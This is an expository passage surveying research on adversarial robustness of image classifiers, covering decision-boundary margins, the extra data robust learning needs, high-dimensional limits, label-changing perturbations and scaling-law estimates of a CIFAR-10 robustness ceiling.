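The distance between inputs of different classes can overstate the margin that a simple boundary can achieve. Suppose an input lies at (0, 0) and its two nearest neighbours from the other class lie at (0.3, 1) and (0.3, −1). Both are 1.04 away, so a curved boundary can stay 0.52 from all three points. A straight boundary can stay only 0.15 away, because it has to pass between the input and the line joining the two neighbours, which is 0.3 from the input.

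Kienitz, Komendantskaya and Lones (2022), in *Comparing Complexities of Decision Boundaries for Robust Training*, apply this idea to image datasets. For each image and each rival class, they take the image's nearest neighbours in that class, as many as an image has pixel values, and find the shortest ℓ2 distance from the image to any weighted average of those neighbours. R* is the smallest such distance in the dataset. On CIFAR-10, R* is 0.578, compared with 1.375 for half the distance between the closest images of different classes. On SVHN, it is 0.255, compared with 0.788. They claim in the abstract that R* is the smaller of the two for common benchmarks, but it is the larger on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST.

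R* for CIFAR-10 is only slightly above the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5, but it describes the worst case in the dataset. Only 132 of the 450,000 pairs of an image and a rival class have a distance below 1.375, so the small R* cannot explain failures on a large share of the images.

Most of the weighted averages in those 132 cases are blurred pictures with no recognisable object. Kienitz and colleagues argue that training with perturbations of size R* or more therefore adds wrong labels to the data, and they report that it reduces robustness and generalisation. But a classifier can give a picture with no true class any label without making a mistake, so R* is better understood as a sign of difficulty than as a strict limit on the margin.

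Kienitz and colleagues also found that the boundaries of robust networks bend more in the few places where a flat boundary has the least room. A robust network from Ding and colleagues gave 93% of the averaged pictures the same label as the original image, compared with 52% for an ordinary network. The extra bending is compatible with the flatter boundaries that Paiton and colleagues measured, because Kienitz and colleagues looked only at those few places.

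Levi and Kontorovich (2024), in *Splitting the Difference on Adversarial Training*, try to keep the boundaries simple by splitting each class in two. For CIFAR-10, the network learns 20 classes, ten for unaltered images and ten for their adversarial versions. During training, PGD alters an image towards a random wrong class, and the altered image is labelled as the adversarial version of its original class. At test time, each original class gets the larger of its two probabilities.

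Their theoretical argument concerns the number of examples needed to learn the boundaries. Suppose each class region is a union of two regions that are half as complex. For k classes and n examples, the limit on the gap between training and test error changes from the first expression to the second:

$$\sqrt{\frac{V+\log(k/\delta)}{n}}\qquad\longrightarrow\qquad\sqrt{\frac{V/2+\log(2k/\delta)}{n}}$$

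V measures the complexity of the original regions, and δ is the probability that the limit does not hold. With V = 1,000, k = 10 and δ = 0.01, splitting lowers the limit by 29%. Levi and Kontorovich call this a plausibility argument, because real classes may not divide as neatly as it assumes.

Their network reached 95.01% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, about the same as with ordinary training. They say they aim for some robustness with little loss of clean accuracy, and do not try to match the most robust networks. The theorem of Tsipras and colleagues still applies when classes are split, because it covers the final prediction of any classifier, including one that merges 20 classes into ten.

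### Robust learning can need more data

The training set may be too small to find a good boundary even if one exists. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues prove this in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) for two Gaussian classes with opposite means. The mean vector has length √d, and the noise in each coordinate is proportional to d^(1/4).

With d = 10,000, means of 1 or −1 in each coordinate, and noise with a standard deviation of 6, a linear classifier that uses a single labelled example as its weight vector already has over 99% clean accuracy. The weights are very noisy, but the noise mostly cancels out when the score is summed over 10,000 coordinates.

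The ℓ∞ margin is the score divided by the sum of the absolute weights. Noise in the weights increases that sum instead of cancelling out. With weights from one labelled example, a typical score is 10,000 and the sum is about 48,500, so a typical margin is about 0.21. Averaging 100 labelled examples reduces the sum to about 10,200 and raises the margin to about 0.98. The extra 99 examples barely improve clean accuracy but make the margin almost five times as large.

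The margin from averaging n examples grows as √n/d^(1/4) until it approaches 1, so withstanding a budget of ε takes a number of examples proportional to ε²√d. Schmidt and colleagues prove that this is enough for budgets up to ¼, and that no learning algorithm can do much better. With fewer than about ε²√d/log d examples, the expected robust error is close to 50%, the same as always giving one answer. If images followed this model, moving from CIFAR-10's 3,072 values to ImageNet's 150,528 would require about seven times as many examples for the same ε.

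The result depends on the distribution. In the paper's second model, every coordinate is 1 or −1, and each example is its class's typical pattern with some coordinates flipped at random. Linear classifiers again need many more examples for robustness. But a classifier that first rounds every coordinate to 1 or −1 removes any perturbation smaller than 1, so a single example can again be enough. Schmidt and colleagues suggest that this is why MNIST, whose pixels are mostly black or white, is so much easier than CIFAR-10.

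*Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) finds a similar difference when the classes don't overlap. Any flat boundary that separates the two classes is accurate. If only one such boundary has the largest possible margin, finding it requires examples near the edges of both classes, and the number needed grows with the dimension of the data.

Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* that much of the additional data can be unlabelled, because training for stability under perturbation, as with the KL term in TRADES, does not require the true label. The gains from unlabelled photographs and synthetic images on CIFAR-10 support this view. However, *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) cites a proof by Chen and colleagues that more data can widen the gap between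 robust and ordinary networks.

### Limits from high-dimensional geometry

In high dimensions, most inputs must lie close to an error, according to other results. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, trained networks to distinguish two concentric spheres with radii of 1 and 1.3 in 500 dimensions. One network made no errors on 20 million random points, but an attack restricted to the inner sphere found errors at an average distance of 0.18. By comparison, the closest pair among 10,000 random points was 1.25 apart.

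"Adversarial Spheres" proves a limit for classifiers that separate two concentric spheres. The average distance from a point on the inner sphere to the nearest error on that sphere is at most about Φ⁻¹(p)/√n, where p is the accuracy there and n is the number of dimensions. For 99% accuracy and n = 500, this is 0.10. Doubling the bound would require reducing the error rate from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 600,000. The proof uses an isoperimetric inequality, by which the average distance to an error region of a given size is largest if the region is a round cap. In high dimensions, nearly all of a sphere's surface lies close to its equator, and even a cap with 1% of the surface extends almost to the equator.

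The limit applies only to classifiers that make errors. A network with squared activations and unlimited training data learned a perfect boundary, so it had no adversarial examples on the spheres. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) uses a different method and claims nearly perfect robustness on this task from a modest amount of data. The distances differ from margins because they are measured to the nearest error on the sphere. A perfect boundary midway between the spheres has a margin of only 0.15.

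Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, derive a limit that does not require the classifier to make errors. Pixel values between 0 and 1 place every image inside a cube. For a class that the classifier assigns to at most half of the cube, the chance that a random member is either misclassified or within an ℓ2 distance of ε from the boundary is at least:

$$1-U\,\frac{e^{-2\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}$$

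U is the highest density of the class, relative to the density of a class spread evenly over the whole cube. If two classes each fill half of the cube evenly, U is 2 for both. Any classifier assigns no more than half of the cube to at least one of them. At ε = 0.5, at least 87% of that class's members are misclassified or vulnerable.

Real images fill the cube far less evenly, which can make the limit uninformative. Suppose every pixel value is below 0.45 in one class and above 0.55 in the other. A classifier that checks whether the average pixel value exceeds 0.5 is always right. With 3,072 values per image, its ℓ2 margins are at least 0.05 × √3,072, or 2.8, more than five times the usual budget. This is consistent with the theorem because U is about 10¹⁰⁶⁵. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) finds that quite robust classifiers also exist when each class occupies a small part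 of a sphere.

The same formula applies to ℓ∞ perturbations, but it is so weak there that at 8/255 it gives no information even for evenly spread classes. Shafahi and colleagues show that some sets nearly reach the limit, so the weakness is not just due to a loose proof.

They also argue that a larger number of pixels does not in itself make networks more vulnerable. If we enlarge an MNIST image by turning each pixel into a 2-by-2 block, every ℓ2 distance doubles, and so does the smallest perturbation that can fool every classifier. In their experiments, networks trained on CIFAR-10 were far more vulnerable than networks trained on MNIST images enlarged to almost the same number of values, even after adversarial training. They attribute this to the greater variety of CIFAR-10 images, which gives a lower U. Nobody knows U for real photographs, so the theorem gives no numerical limit for CIFAR-10.

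*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) proves that convolutional networks with random weights have adversarial examples. The result is weak evidence about trained networks, because training changes the weights to move the boundary.

### A boundary pushed too far

A large margin is useful only if the true label stays the same throughout it. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) studies invariance-based adversarial examples, which are small perturbations that change the label people would give an image but not the network's prediction. If people see a different class in an image at distance ε* from the original, a network that keeps the original's label beyond ε* misclassifies that image.

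Researchers tested on MNIST whether perturbations within an ℓ∞ budget ε could change the digit that people see. For each test image, their automated attack found the most similar training image of a different digit, after small shifts and rotations, and moved the test image as far towards it as the budget allowed. An attack succeeded if at least 70% of the people who labelled the result agreed on a new digit. On 100 test images, the automated attack succeeded on 21% at ε = 0.3 and 37% at ε = 0.4. When the researchers made the changes by hand, the success rates were 26% and 88%.

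One network was certified robust at ε = 0.4 on 87% of test images, but its labels matched people's on only 60% of the automated examples and 12% of the handmade ones. These failures counted as successes in its certified accuracy, because certification relies on the original label remaining correct.

The MNIST results also show a weakness in the class-separation measurements. People changed their answer for about a quarter of the images at a budget of 0.3, which should be safe by that standard because half the smallest distance between different digits is 0.37. The measurements cover only distances between images in the dataset, which does not include the altered images.

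Tramèr and colleagues found that even training for budgets below 0.1 made MNIST networks more vulnerable to these attacks than ordinary training did. They argue that no simple choice of norm will solve the problem, because a distance that always ranked images of the same class as closer than images of another class would be enough to classify every image correctly.

HAT partly addresses this problem by trying to limit excessive margins, but it uses the same maximum distance for every image. MMA and DyART also stop enlarging a margin at a fixed maximum. On CIFAR-10, MMA's maximum of 32/255 exceeds the 27/255 margin guaranteed by the separation between the closest pair of training images.

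### A ceiling for CIFAR-10

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, estimated how far data and computation can raise robust accuracy at 8/255. They trained wide residual networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images of varying quality. They then fitted formulas to the results. For perfect synthetic images, one of these is:

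$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E$$

L is the TRADES loss on attacked test images, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training images. A larger network reduces the first term and more data reduces the second, but E is the part of the loss that neither affects. E is 0.48 in one version of the formula and 0.52 in another, which corresponds to robust accuracy of about 90%.

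The formulas also implied that the previous best network was too large for the computation used to train it. A network with 79 million parameters, trained with the same amount of computation, reached 71.59% accuracy under AutoAttack, while the older network, with 267 million, reached 70.69%. Bartoldson and colleagues used more computation to train the network that leads RobustBench, at 73.71%. But they estimate that reaching about 90% would take 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, while training their best network took somewhat over 10²¹.

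This ceiling is extrapolated far beyond the data. It also assumes the TRADES loss and wide residual networks, so it does not show what another way of moving the boundary could achieve.

To find out whether people do better, three members of the research team labelled the 2,629 attacked images that fooled the best network, and got about 64% right on average. If people labelled the other 7,371 images correctly, their overall accuracy would be 90.46%, close to the formula's ceiling. The agreement may be partly a coincidence. Three researchers are a small group, and they also misread some of the unaltered images, so the attack does not explain all their errors.

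The team classed 727 of the images as invalid, meaning the original label no longer fitted. GPT-4 served as a fourth labeller, and an image counted as valid if two of the four labellers got it right or one person did with high confidence. In 39% of the invalid images, most of the people made the same wrong choice as the network, often because the attack had produced a clear picture of another class. The other invalid images showed no clear object.

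These invalid images account for 7.27 points of the network's 26.29% robust error. Removing them from the test raises its robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%, so they explain only part of the error. They also show that a budget of 8/255 can change what people see, even though the closest CIFAR-10 training images with different labels are almost seven times that far apart. Bartoldson and colleagues suggest removing invalid images from the benchmark and designing attacks that preserve the true label.

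### What one norm leaves out

A margin under one norm guarantees only a small margin under another. On CIFAR-10, an ℓ2 margin of 0.5 guarantees an ℓ∞ margin of only 0.5/√3,072, or about 2.3/255. An ℓ∞ margin of 8/255 guarantees an ℓ2 margin of only 0.031, because an ℓ2 attacker can put the whole change into one pixel value. A network's actual margin under the second norm may be larger than the guarantee, but tests under the first norm cannot establish this.

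Ordinary changes to an image can lie far outside both budgets. Moving a picture with a sharp black-and-white edge by one pixel changes some values from 0 to 1, which is about 32 times the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, but people would still give it the same label. Tsipras and colleagues mention rotations, shifts and smooth distortions as alternative sets of perturbations, and say the right choice depends on the application. In text, an attacker replaces whole words, so a defender has to specify which substitutions preserve the meaning.

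Average robust accuracy can also hide weak classes. If nine CIFAR-10 classes have 60% robust accuracy and the tenth has 10%, the average is still 55%. *A.I. Robustness* (2022), a survey, cites research that found differences in both accuracy and robustness between classes in adversarially trained networks. In the same research, adjusting the weight of each class during training reduced overall performance. Geometry may contribute to this, because where two classes lie close together, moving the boundary away from one brings it closer to the other. Yang and colleagues recommend the stricter goal of maintaining accuracy in each class separately and testing attacks that exploit imbalances in the data.
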